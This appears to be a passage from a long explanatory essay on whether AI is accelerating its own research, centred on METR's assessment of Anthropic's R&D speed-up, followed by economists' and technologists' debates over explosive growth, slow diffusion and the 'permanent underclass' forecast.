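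Companies may also get better at making large groups of agents useful. Phil Trammell, who co-wrote *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, makes this point in Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. He thinks automating research will still probably lead to a technological explosion, but that its timing depends on how fast technology improves people's ability to use more and more research effort at once. The usual models leave this out. Human researchers needed writing, printing and digital networks to work together in large numbers. AI agents can exchange information much faster than people, but somebody still has to work out how to divide a hard problem among a million of them.

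## What has been measured inside the AI companies

Most of these estimates rely on data from years when people did nearly all of the research. The AI companies have newer data but publish little of it. Anthropic let METR examine its internal records from August 12 to October 29, 2026, and METR published the results on November 5 in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*.

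### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR assigned the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff to the assessment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and studied test scores for unreleased models, training compute, staff numbers, code output and spending on AI agents. METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens for the work.

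METR judged that in October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Mowshowitz quotes METR's caveat that it would not be surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3. That range is METR's judgment based on all the evidence it saw. The narrower range in some news reports, 1.5 to 2.8, is the 95 percent confidence interval for a single measurement.

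The measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. As hugobowne explains in *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a statistical method called item response theory places models and tests on one scale, so analysts can compare models that took different tests. Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of tests, most of them Anthropic's own. Analysts look for acceleration by fitting two straight lines to the scores over time and comparing the slopes. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before.

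METR's figure varies considerably with the method. Other choices of analysis gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's figure is higher than the estimate of 1.7 Anthropic had published with its Haiku 5.5 model because METR included newer models that Anthropic has not released.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current speed-up, which would mean AI alone has raised the pace about 1.8-fold. AI speeds up the research mainly by assisting people. METR concluded that AI cannot yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life".

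METR also saw no sign that a shortage of compute, data or algorithmic ideas would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. This finding bears directly on the dispute over compute bottlenecks, but METR has little confidence in it because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information.

### What the public cannot check

Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not already public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. It also removed most of the reasoning behind the 80 percent figure, as Luisa Rodriguez notes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*. The rise in test scores is fairly well documented, but outsiders have to rely on METR's word for its cause and for the lack of bottlenecks.

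Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that explaining the speed-up in detail would be commercially sensitive and would give others "a roadmap" for going faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions, so the redactions did not let Anthropic decide what METR concluded. The redacted evidence does not seem to have been conclusive, since METR writes that much of it had several plausible interpretations and that researchers on both sides were unsure how to combine it.

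Bot Mutiny lists two other awkward details that METR disclosed. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides compute between safety research and making models more capable. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

Some evidence favors METR's figure over Anthropic's public statements. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version of the same document, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and considered it plausible that it had already passed two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports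 that METR concluded the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration".

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold that is met if the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. Anthropic has told prospective shareholders only that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, but Ajeya Cotra, in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), thinks it already has. Cotra works at METR but had no part in its review of Anthropic's risk report and did not see the redacted evidence. That review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agrees with the company that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but says they might already have passed its early-warning threshold.

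### Other explanations for the speed-up

AI progress has nearly doubled in pace before, and the usual explanation was reasoning models rather than AI systems doing research to improve themselves. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90 percent acceleration in the best public scores to April 2024. The acceleration roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and with heavier use of reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures and also attributed it to reasoning models.

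That earlier change falls at the start of METR's baseline period, so it can't explain the new one, but it weakens one argument that AI is the cause. Rodriguez says that a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough may have started Anthropic's speed-up but cannot explain why it has lasted. But after April 2024, a change in training methods seems to have kept progress at a higher rate for well over a year. METR may have good reasons to rule out something similar at Anthropic, but they are not in the public version.

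The speed-up might also have been a single jump. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, scored 5.8 points above the trend of its predecessors. That trend rose about 13.6 points a year, so Mythos was roughly five months early. Claude Opus 4.7, which followed, was only one point above the old trend. Judging by the public models alone, one could reasonably conclude that Anthropic had built one unusually good model and then returned to the earlier trend. Mowshowitz grants this, but points out that the internal models don't match that explanation. Anthropic finished training three more between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, and their scores follow the steeper line. Three models are not many, but they are the best available evidence against a single jump.

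METR gives reasons why Anthropic's early growth may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the change. If a normal rate for that period would have been 25 percent higher, the measured 1.9 would fall to about 1.5. The estimate of 1.4 for all developers fits this explanation, though METR also considers whether other companies tune their models to public tests more than Anthropic does.

Money is another possible explanation. Benjamin Todd notes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic's revenue had been growing about tenfold a year, compared with three- or fourfold at OpenAI, and that revenue pays for more compute. METR's finding about training compute rules out the simplest version of this explanation, but money also buys staff, data and experiments, and METR thinks causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025.

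Problems with the tests themselves are harder to correct for. Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly *saturated*, meaning that models score close to the maximum and differ only on a few remaining questions. METR's time-horizon chart has the same problem. Its interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, as Lee (2026) notes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. Saturation mainly adds noise, which could hide a real acceleration as easily as create the appearance of one. Training models on tasks that resemble Anthropic's own tests, which make up most of AECI, would raise the scores.

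METR also has reasons to suspect an error in the other direction. AECI has sometimes risen more slowly than AI's real-world effects, according to *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German reprint of METR's summary. METR's conclusion also applies only to well-specified tasks, and many research tasks are not well specified.

### What AI agents can do unaided

OpenAI has published success rates for its agents on research tasks, grouped by how long each task would take a person. Without help, the agents complete 86 percent of tasks that would take under 15 minutes. Their time horizon at an 80 percent success rate is roughly 15 minutes. On METR's benchmark, the best models had horizons of at least 16 hours by the spring of 2026.

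As with Naam's figures, part of the difference arises because METR's headline time horizon requires a model to succeed only half the time, and because the people METR times are new to each project.

METR's tasks also differ from real ones. In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin cites METR's own list of differences: the tasks are scored automatically and involve no other agents, resources are seldom tight, and mistakes seldom have serious consequences. Lee adds that in a workplace it may be unclear what needs doing, and colleagues can disagree afterwards about whether someone did it well. An automatic score can miss much of this. In a study listed in METR's *Notes*, maintainers of software projects would have rejected about half of the AI-written code that passed a benchmark's tests.

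METR found that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that would take a person nearly five hours, while 99.9 percent of turns by Anthropic's coding agent last less than about 42 minutes. Comparing these figures directly is a mistake because, as Anthropic explains in a passage that the website Ftrain quotes, the first is a person's working time and the second is the model's running time. OpenAI's horizon is also in human time, so confusing the two measures does not explain why it is short.

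An AI with an 86 percent success rate can speed up research a great deal, but researchers still have to check each result and fix the failures. If nobody fixed them, a project of ten such tasks, each with an independent 86 percent chance of success, would succeed only 22 percent of the time.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an account of recursive self-improvement, gives more weight to the benchmarks. One of them, CORE-Bench, tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. Models succeeded about 20 percent of the time in 2024 and had saturated the test fifteen months later. As Anthropic says, reproducing a result is a prerequisite for original research, but somebody else has already chosen the question and found a method that works.

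Anthropic has also charted Claude's changing role in its research. According to Mowshowitz, Todd extrapolated from the company's data that Claude would be leading internal research by mid-2027 and might be close to fully automating it by the end of that year. The extrapolation assumes that the step from assistant to leader is about the same size as the earlier ones. It could be far larger, because a leader has to decide which questions are worth asking.

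The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor and colleagues tested something closer to that in what they call shadow evaluations. They gave AI two research questions that human researchers had worked on but not yet published, along with six days and $3,000 of credits. Those researchers judged the two resulting papers and rejected both. Two papers are too few to establish a failure rate, and researchers may be hard on rivals who answer their own question differently. Still, the test covers the choice of method, the experiments and the argument together, and the AI couldn't simply copy the answer because the human work was unpublished. The outcome agrees with METR's finding that AI at Anthropic mostly assists people.

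### Why people misjudge their own speed-up

Staff at Anthropic report much larger gains than any of this suggests. Those with access to the most capable internal model said they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express. That is twice what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. The answers came from interviews and informal polls on Slack. Infobae reports that METR considers the polls very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and one person's productivity gain is not the same as the company's.

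A trial METR ran in early 2025 gave it good reason to distrust such answers. Sixteen experienced programmers worked through 246 real tasks on open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. They expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20 percent, but the tasks took them 19 percent longer with AI.

The result is now mainly out of date as a measure of AI, since the models of early 2025 were far weaker. When METR repeated the trial with newer tools, programmers from the first trial took about 18 percent less time with AI, though the confidence interval ran from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. Many programmers would not submit tasks that they might have to do without AI, so the new trial tended to miss the work where AI helped most, and METR thought the true gain was probably larger. Programmers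 in the first trial misjudged how AI affected their speed, which remains a good reason for caution about every later survey.

Faulty memory is not the only problem with these surveys. METR (2026) asked AI users separately about their speed and the value of what they produced, because the two can differ greatly. A programmer who uses AI to build ten small tools that were never worth building by hand has done far more work, but has not become ten times as valuable. Staff may also judge the effect of AI by comparing their best afternoon with an ordinary one. When METR (2026) reviewed an earlier survey of Anthropic staff, it found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk because of its sample, framing and coarse questions.

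Measuring output avoids relying on people's own estimates of how fast they work. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal view that some colleagues dispute, argues that this implies researchers more than doubled their total output through coding agents alone. In a simple model where coding and the rest of the job matter equally, eight times as much code gives √8, or about 2.8, times the output.

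Kwa assumes that a line of code is as good and as concise as it was before 2025, which is doubtful when a model writes it. A reader also objected to Kwa that their own team could now test more product ideas but found good ones about as often as before.

### From faster researchers to a runaway loop

Cotra shows that a twelvefold gain in productivity can be consistent with a doubling of progress. AI progress comes from better software and from more compute, and METR found that growth in training compute had not sped up. If each normally supplies half of the progress, software progress must triple to double the total. Finding better software takes both labour and experiments, and if the two matter equally, tripling its pace with no extra compute for experiments takes nine times as much labour.

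Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* provides a lower estimate to compare with the self-reports. Its author guessed that AI was really speeding up researchers' work about 1.55-fold at a time when staff were reporting a factor of four. The same arithmetic gives these results:

| Speed-up of researchers' work | Speed-up of software progress | Speed-up of overall progress |
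|---|---|---|
| 1.55 (Redwood Research's guess) | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 4 (staff reports at that time) | 2 | 1.5 |
| 9 | 3 | 2 |
| 12 (staff reports in October 2026) | 3.5 | 2.2 |

Cotra settles on roughly tenfold, with a wide margin, because faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner. That is close to what staff report. Cotra finds the agreement surprisingly good, but it confirms little, because one number comes from a very simple equation and the other from a poll that METR hardly trusts. If compute limits research more strictly than the equation assumes, even a hundredfold gain in labour might not double overall progress, and something else would have to explain METR's result. The table does show that if AI is the main cause, METR's finding and the guess of 1.55 cannot both describe October 2026. In that case, either researchers have become several times faster since the spring or the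 equation is wrong.

If the acceleration compounds, as Cotra next supposes, a simple extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. Cotra calls this extrapolation naive, and a doubling of the pace of progress is not enough to support it. As ideas get harder to find, AI has to help more and more just to keep progress at twice its old rate. AI could therefore contribute more every month, in a feedback loop that is strong by historical standards, without speeding up progress any further.

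METR's main measurement can't distinguish these possibilities. It uses two straight lines, which can show that the pace changed around October 2025 but assume a constant pace before and after the change. METR does mention signs that some growth rates have increased further, which would be evidence of compounding, and gives them as a reason why its estimate may be too low. The clearest public evidence of compounding would be a second change in slope, with Anthropic's scores rising noticeably faster in 2027 than in 2026 without a matching surge in compute or staff. If they keep rising at the 2026 rate, AI will have given the company one large increase in speed.

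## Would superior intelligence quickly remake the world?

If Anthropic's scores did start rising faster again and its research outpaced its human staff, the immediate result would be some very capable software in a few data centres, with no change yet in hospitals, courts or building sites. Technologik's *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) points out that people often confuse faster progress in models with faster change in society, though the second depends on how organisations adopt the models. The claim that society would change quickly is the fourth in the chain, and a person could accept the first three and still reject it.

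### Amodei's compressed century

The best-known optimistic account is Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He imagines a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and can work alone for days or weeks. Its owner can run millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. Amodei calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

Amodei does not think such a country would transform the world in days, because intelligence "isn't magic fairy dust". He lists what would hold it back: the speed of the physical world, missing data, systems too complex or chaotic to predict, human rules and habits, and the laws of physics. He gives the example of an air force that is short of planes, which gains little from more pilots. He says we should likewise ask how much extra intelligence would help with each task, given the supply of everything else.

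Amodei thinks powerful AI would help a great deal in biology. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, often a new tool or technique, drives more than half of all progress in the field. The same few people make many of these discoveries, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Some discoveries could also have come much sooner. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to turn it into a general method of editing genes. Amodei guesses that powerful AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as often, fitting 50 to 100 years of progress into 5 to 10 years. He is very sceptical that it could fit 100 years into one, because some experiments have to wait for the results of others.

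CRISPR shows that a useful idea can go unnoticed for decades. It is weaker evidence for Amodei's belief that hundreds more remain to be found, because the clue that led to it looks obvious only in hindsight. In 1990 that clue was one biological curiosity among many, and most of the others led nowhere. An AI would have to work out which ones deserved attention, and that often takes experiments.

### Growth when machines replace workers

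Economists make an argument that doesn't depend on any one science. In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even. They define explosive growth as a year in which world output rises at least 30 percent above its previous peak, a rate at which an economy doubles in less than three years.

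At present a country can invest its output in more machines, but it can't manufacture more workers, so each extra machine adds less than the last. If AI can replace workers, the process changes:

1. AI workers and machines produce goods and services.
2. Their owners spend part of the proceeds on more chips and machines, until they have twice as many of both.
3. Twice as many workers with twice as many machines produce about twice as much.
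4. Some of the new workers do research, which makes all the others more productive.

The estimates that Erdil and Besiroglu use imply that doubling research effort eventually makes the American economy about 25 percent more productive. Doubling all inputs, including research effort, therefore raises output about 2.5-fold. Because output grows by more than the inputs did, the economy can invest proportionately more in the next round, and growth accelerates.

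For the economy as a whole, *r* is only about 0.32 on these estimates. A software loop would fade at that value, but the economic loop can still accelerate, because doubling the workforce and its machines doubles output even without new ideas. However, the economic loop requires AI that can replace people in most kinds of work, including physical work, and each round involves a lot of construction.

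Erdil and Besiroglu also calculate how fast the economy would grow without new ideas. If the computing needed to replace one worker costs $15,000, growth exceeds 30 percent a year in an economy that invests about 20 percent of its output, an ordinary rate for a Western country. The $15,000 rests on an estimate that the brain performs 10¹⁵ operations a second. If the true number is ten times higher, the economy would have to invest all of its output to grow that fast. At the rate chip prices were falling, cheaper chips could make up that difference in eight or nine years. Erdil and Besiroglu acknowledge that the calculation leaves out the cost of robots, so it fits office work much better than physical work such as bricklaying.

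### Weak links

Garicano expects AI to matter as much as the Industrial Revolution but doubts that growth will be as fast as many people in Silicon Valley predict. In a 2026 interview with Yascha Mounk, he said that AI could invent any number of compounds to treat cancer, but each would still need years of clinical trials and regulatory approval. Mounk gave house building as another example. He recalled Altman pointing out of a hotel window in about 2018 and predicting that robots would be building homes there within three to five years. Builders already know how to put up houses, but planning law holds them back.

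Slow trials delay new drugs, but they don't necessarily limit how many arrive each year. If trials take six years whatever AI does, and laboratories start sending ten times as many good drugs into them, patients will see no change for six years and then get ten times as many new drugs every year. The number will stay low only if something else is scarce, such as volunteers for the trials or doctors to run them.

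Amodei argues that trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, so researchers need huge studies to detect any benefit. A drug with twice the effect generally needs only about a quarter as many patients to prove it. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines against COVID in nine months, and Amodei thinks about a year from start to finish is realistic for drugs that work really well. This argument is convincing for infections, where a strong effect shows up quickly, but less so for ageing, where the effects take decades to appear and researchers would first need a reliable early measure that predicts them.

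In growth theory, a *weak link* is a slowly improving task that the economy cannot do without. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), which reviews this literature, describes a model by Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti in which AI can automate both production and research, but slowly improving human work still limits growth. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes their result more strongly, saying it shows that automation produces explosive growth only if it removes every weak link.

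That seems to contradict Erdil and Besiroglu, who calculate that output could rise a hundredfold even if people still had to do a tenth of all tasks. But both can be right, because a weak link that never disappears puts a ceiling on output, and the ceiling may be very high. If people keep a share *f* of tasks, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, output can rise by a factor of (1/*f*)^(1/(1 − σ)):

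| Share of tasks left to people | σ = 0 (no substitution) | σ = 1/3 | σ = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 2-fold | 2.8-fold | 4-fold |
| 25 percent | 4-fold | 8-fold | 16-fold |
| 10 percent | 10-fold | 32-fold | 100-fold |

The first column reflects people moving to the tasks that still need them. When only a tenth of tasks are left, ten times as many people can work on each. The other columns are higher because plenty of automated work partly makes up for the shortage of human work.

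These numbers assume that AI can do unlimited amounts of the automated work and that everyone can retrain. The first assumption clearly fails at high elasticities. At 0.87, the top of the range that Erdil and Besiroglu cite for labour and capital, the formula gives a roughly fifty-million-fold increase. The growth rate also depends on how long the increase takes. A hundredfold rise over ten years means growth of 58 percent a year, but over fifty years it means less than 10 percent a year, which is not explosive by Erdil and Besiroglu's definition.

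So the dispute is mostly about how many tasks will still need people, and for how long. Some will need them because the law requires it. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, accounts for tasks that hold one another back but leaves out rules that might reserve work for people such as lawyers and judges. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* treats human checking as the most important bottleneck, and the amount to check grows as AI produces more.

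Erdil and Besiroglu think regulation is unlikely to prevent explosive growth, because the rewards for avoiding the rules would be so large. Britain once banned the export of textile machinery and the emigration of skilled workers, but smugglers got both out, and the government had abandoned the bans by the 1840s. But planning law has kept housing scarce in many rich cities for decades, even though relaxing it would make a lot of people richer.

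### Narayanan and Kapoor's four stages

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI with electricity. They expect AI to change society as much as the Industrial Revolution did, but over decades. Models improve first, then companies turn them into products, people begin to use the products, and finally organisations rebuild themselves around what the products can do. The last stage is the slowest.

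Narayanan restated the argument in a keynote in Seoul on July 9, 2026, which the newsletter AI as Normal Technology published as *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026). When electricity arrived, factory owners tried to replace their big steam engines with electric power without changing anything else, but this didn't work. Over the next 40 years they learned to deliver power wherever they needed it and arrange the building around an assembly line. They also had to change how they trained, hired and fired people. Narayanan thinks AI will require a similar reorganisation and that it has not really started even in software engineering, where workers took up AI early.

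He made one large concession, that his framework holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, and he named recursive self-improvement as a possible cause. But he denied that companies could reach any milestone in the laboratory that would suddenly put everyone out of work. The two claims are consistent, since a breakthrough could make the history of electricity a poor guide to the next twenty years without immediately changing how offices run.

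Those who expect rapid change reply that the incentives are much stronger this time. According to *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, an account of a debate between Kapoor and Lifland in May 2025, profit and rivalry with China overcome the obstacles in the AI 2027 scenario, partly through special economic zones with fewer rules. Lifland conceded that the slower path was plausible but thought it much less likely. The comparison with electricity is also imperfect, because a sufficiently capable AI could at least draw up plans for redesigning a factory around itself, which an electric motor couldn't do.

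In *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, an interview from early 2026, Patel says that people use slow diffusion to excuse models that can't do the job. He argues that if AI were as useful as a person, it should be easier to bring in than a person. Employers already pay more than $50 trillion a year in wages and regularly hire strangers. An AI, he says, could read a company's entire message history in minutes, and an employer who had vetted one copy could hire a thousand more without risk.

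Amodei answered that even his company's coding agent takes time to spread. At a large firm, lawyers and security staff have to approve it, and executives have to justify the cost and then introduce it to perhaps 3,000 developers, so big firms adopt it many months after start-ups. He concluded that AI will spread "much faster than any previous technology" but not instantly. His examples explain a delay of months or a few years, but not decades. If Patel is right, slow uptake today mainly reflects what AI can't yet do, and uptake could speed up quite suddenly once AI gains those abilities.

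The two sides also disagree about how AI will learn the jobs it can't do now. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan says that AI has finished learning from the internet and must now learn by doing, so slow adoption holds back further progress. Self-driving cars took decades for this reason. The optimists again point to a future method that would learn from as few examples as people need. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* estimates that companies could then collect the data for every job in a few months, so slow adoption would no longer hold AI back.

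Noah Smith, the economist who writes Noahpinion, suggests a pattern between the two. A technology does little until it becomes good enough to be worth adopting for a particular use. It then spreads quickly through that use, raises productivity sharply, and stops. He cites studies of electrification and of computer-controlled machines, and calls the result "little local Singularities".

This is compatible with Narayanan's 40 years. If each of twenty industries changes completely within two years, but they start two years apart, the whole process still takes four decades, and growth looks steady in the national statistics. Society would change abruptly only if many industries crossed their thresholds at about the same time. Past inventions rarely caused that, but a general gain in AI ability might, since one new model can be good enough for accountants, designers and engineers in the same month.

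### Does being smarter keep paying off?

All of this assumes that more intelligence would remain useful if people let it work. In July 2026, after an AI model disproved the Jacobian conjecture, an 87-year-old problem in algebra, Smith asked on Noahpinion why the world still looked much the same. One possible answer is that intelligence has diminishing returns. Smith had written earlier that Terence Tao is superhuman at mathematics but would probably sound like any other fairly smart person when discussing where to have lunch.

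Chollet, whom Smith quotes, describes intelligence as the efficiency with which a mind turns information into skill. On this view, improving it is like making a ball rounder, with little left to gain past a certain point. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly think that chance limits how well anyone can forecast an election, and that trained people are already close to that limit. They therefore predict that AI will not be meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting geopolitical events.

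The investor Clifford Sosin extends the argument to complex systems in general, where small errors grow. If the error in a forecast doubles every two days, measurements a thousand times more precise would extend the forecast by only about 20 days. A cleverer forecaster with the same measurements would gain even less.

These are good reasons to expect a limit on how well AI can do some tasks, but they apply less to others. An engineer can choose materials and designs that behave predictably, which a weather forecaster can't do. Amodei had also listed chaotic systems as a limit, so he and Smith disagree mainly about how much valuable work AI can do within such limits. Smith doesn't conclude that AI will disappoint. Even if no machine is ever much wiser than the wisest person, companies can build as many machines as they can pay for, which they can't do with people.

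### Nordhaus's tests and the 2026 figures

Economists have tried to work out what the approach of a singularity would look like in ordinary statistics. Nordhaus (2015), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, built a growth model in which everything depends on how easily information technology can replace other inputs. If it can replace them easily, investment in computers feeds on itself. He derived six signs to look for:

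- capital readily replaces labour;
- productivity growth rises;
- a larger share of income goes to the owners of capital;
- the stock of capital grows faster than output;
- computers and software make up more of that stock;
- official statistics miss a growing part of productivity growth.

Nordhaus found that the singularity was not near, and he kept that conclusion when he published the paper in a journal in 2021.

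The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* now updates the exercise every month. It keeps three of the six signs and adds others, such as interest rates and electricity generation. The lab dropped the ratio of capital to output because its economists expect it to fall eventually, whereas Nordhaus expected it to rise. On July 1, 2026, two of the twelve indicators gave strong evidence of a transformation, four gave mild evidence, and six were neutral, including output growth and both measures of productivity growth. The lab saw "no decisive evidence of transformation at present".

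Even the two strong results, the share of income that goes to capital and the share of software and research in business assets, are less striking than they sound, because both had been rising for years before the current AI boom. The lab compares each indicator with its level in 2010, so an indicator can reach the top category just by continuing an earlier trend.

Surveys of companies suggest that adoption is still shallow. In December 2026, Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* cited Census Bureau figures showing that a quarter of American businesses use AI, including more than 60 percent of those in computing and publishing. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 37 percent of companies reported some effect on operating profit, no more than in the previous survey. Employment has changed little overall, although Garicano mentions early signs of a decline among junior staff in the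 jobs most exposed to AI.

None of these numbers measures how much work AI does. A firm can use AI every day for very little of its work. In data cited in Narayanan's slides, about 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. His figures imply that AI makes those hours a quarter more productive, which would raise productivity across the economy by less than 1 percent.

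Profit is a poor measure for a different reason. If every firm in an industry uses AI to cut its costs, competition may force them all to pass the savings on to customers, and no firm reports a gain. Productivity statistics should eventually show such savings, so the lack of a break in their trend is better evidence that the effects are still small.

But small effects now do not rule out large ones soon. In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, Demirer, Horton and Immorlica (2026) model a job as a series of steps that depend on one another. If a job has nine steps and AI can do all but the fifth, a person has to take over halfway, do that step and hand the work back. Once AI learns the fifth step, it can do all nine without stopping. The last improvement may be no bigger than earlier ones, but it saves far more time. In the data Demirer and colleagues examine, AI is indeed more likely to do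 a step when it also does the neighbouring ones.

### How long a delay would count against the forecast?

The forecast of sudden change needs a deadline, because otherwise disappointing figures can always be taken to mean that the threshold is still ahead. Amodei has come closest to giving one. In the interview with Patel, he guessed that trillions of dollars in revenue would follow the country of geniuses within one or two years, or possibly five. He allows five to ten years for biology.

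It is hard to know when to start counting. Amodei said in early 2026 that the country of geniuses did not exist yet, and that if it did, "everyone in this room would know it". If people are meant to recognise it by its effects on the world, the forecast can never fail. It would be fairer to set the date using tests of ability alone, such as whether a model outperforms leading scientists across most fields while working unaided for weeks. Sosin and Smith think superintelligence, or something like it, has already arrived. If they are right and it is what Amodei had in mind, AI companies should be earning trillions by about 2031.

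Narayanan's forecast also needs a deadline, because he could use his exception for a discontinuity to explain away almost any surprise. Software is the obvious place to test the forecast, since AI became useful there first. He speculates that companies may stop buying software and have AI write their own, and he expects such changes to take decades. If most large companies have switched by 2030, he will have been wrong about the industry he uses as his main example. If hardly any have, even though AI can write and maintain whole programs without help, it will be hard to argue that hospitals and building sites are about to change suddenly.

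## The claim that society will split into owners and a permanent underclass

If AI takes decades to spread, as Narayanan expects, most people will have time to retrain, retire or vote for a different tax system. The forecast of a permanent underclass assumes they have only a few years before machines do the work, after which nobody can earn their way out of poverty and families stay rich or poor permanently.

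### From a 1964 memorandum to a San Francisco joke

The Swedish economist Gunnar Myrdal brought the word "under-class" into American debate in 1962. He used it for people whom economic change had left unemployed, underemployed or unemployable. Two years later, the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution (1964), a group of activists, professors and technologists, warned President Lyndon Johnson that automation could create a "permanent impoverished and jobless class" amid potential abundance.

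The civil rights activist Tom Kahn used Myrdal's word the same year in *The Economics of Equality*, a pamphlet for the League for Industrial Democracy. As Robert Aponte explains, Kahn thought the long-term unemployed were slipping into an under-class because their unemployment seemed permanent. He had in mind mainly Black workers, older men, young men, farm labourers and people who had not finished school. In the pamphlet's foreword, the union leader A. Philip Randolph and the writer Michael Harrington added that computers were already reaching white-collar and even executive jobs.

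Mass unemployment did not follow, and by 1966 fewer than 4 percent of American workers were out of a job. This is only weak evidence against today's version of the forecast, because the computers of 1964 could do very little of the work that employers paid people to do. The sociologist Loïc Wacquant traces how Washington think tanks turned "underclass", Myrdal's term for an economic condition, into a racially loaded label for the behaviour of the urban poor.

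The current use of "permanent underclass" began as an inside joke among San Francisco's tech workers. City Journal quotes one version, "You have [blank] months to escape the permanent underclass," in which readers fill in the blank with their own guess at when AI will automate almost all work. Executives were soon saying similar things in earnest. In January 2026 Amodei published an essay of roughly 20,000 words on the risks of AI. *Silicon Valley Is Bracing for a Permanent Underclass* (Jasmine Sun, 2026) quotes his warning of an "unemployed or very-low-wage 'underclass'" of people with "lower intellectual ability". Amodei expects that group to grow as AI overtakes more people, so in his account ability mainly determines who falls into it first. A few weeks later Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, predicted that AI would fully automate most professional work at a computer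 within a year, by early 2027.

### What Sun heard in private

Sun's essay, which the New York Times published on April 30, 2026, brought the phrase to a much wider audience. Sun, who lives in San Francisco, interviewed more than 50 researchers, economists and policy specialists for the essay, according to her *notes on AI, labor, and China*. She writes that most people she knows in the industry think the median person is "screwed" and have no idea what to do about it. She described a "sense of bifurcation" to the New Yorker.

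Sun's sources were generally optimistic on the record but much gloomier in private. In an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Sun said she asks AI researchers off the record what advice they would give an ordinary 17-year-old who gets Bs at school. Almost all, whatever their politics, said they didn't know and that few jobs might be left.

Sun found a similar gap inside OpenAI. In 2021 Altman wrote that most people would end up worse off than they were at the time unless public policy adapted. Several sources told her that after the lobbyist Chris Lehane joined in 2024, his team gave low priority to economic research that might produce unflattering results. Lehane told Sun he wanted work that would inform policy, not "niche" academic studies. By spring 2026 Altman was saying that his intuitions about a jobs apocalypse had been "just off".

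Outsiders can't check what anonymous sources told Sun, and the people she knows are not a random sample. But she found that talk of mass job losses was louder in private than in public, which suggests it is not only marketing. Her interviews are good evidence that many people in the industry believe the forecast, but much weaker evidence that it is right. She points out that most AI researchers have only worked in software, which is easier to automate than most jobs. She does not expect a mass jobs apocalypse herself, but is only about 50 percent confident.

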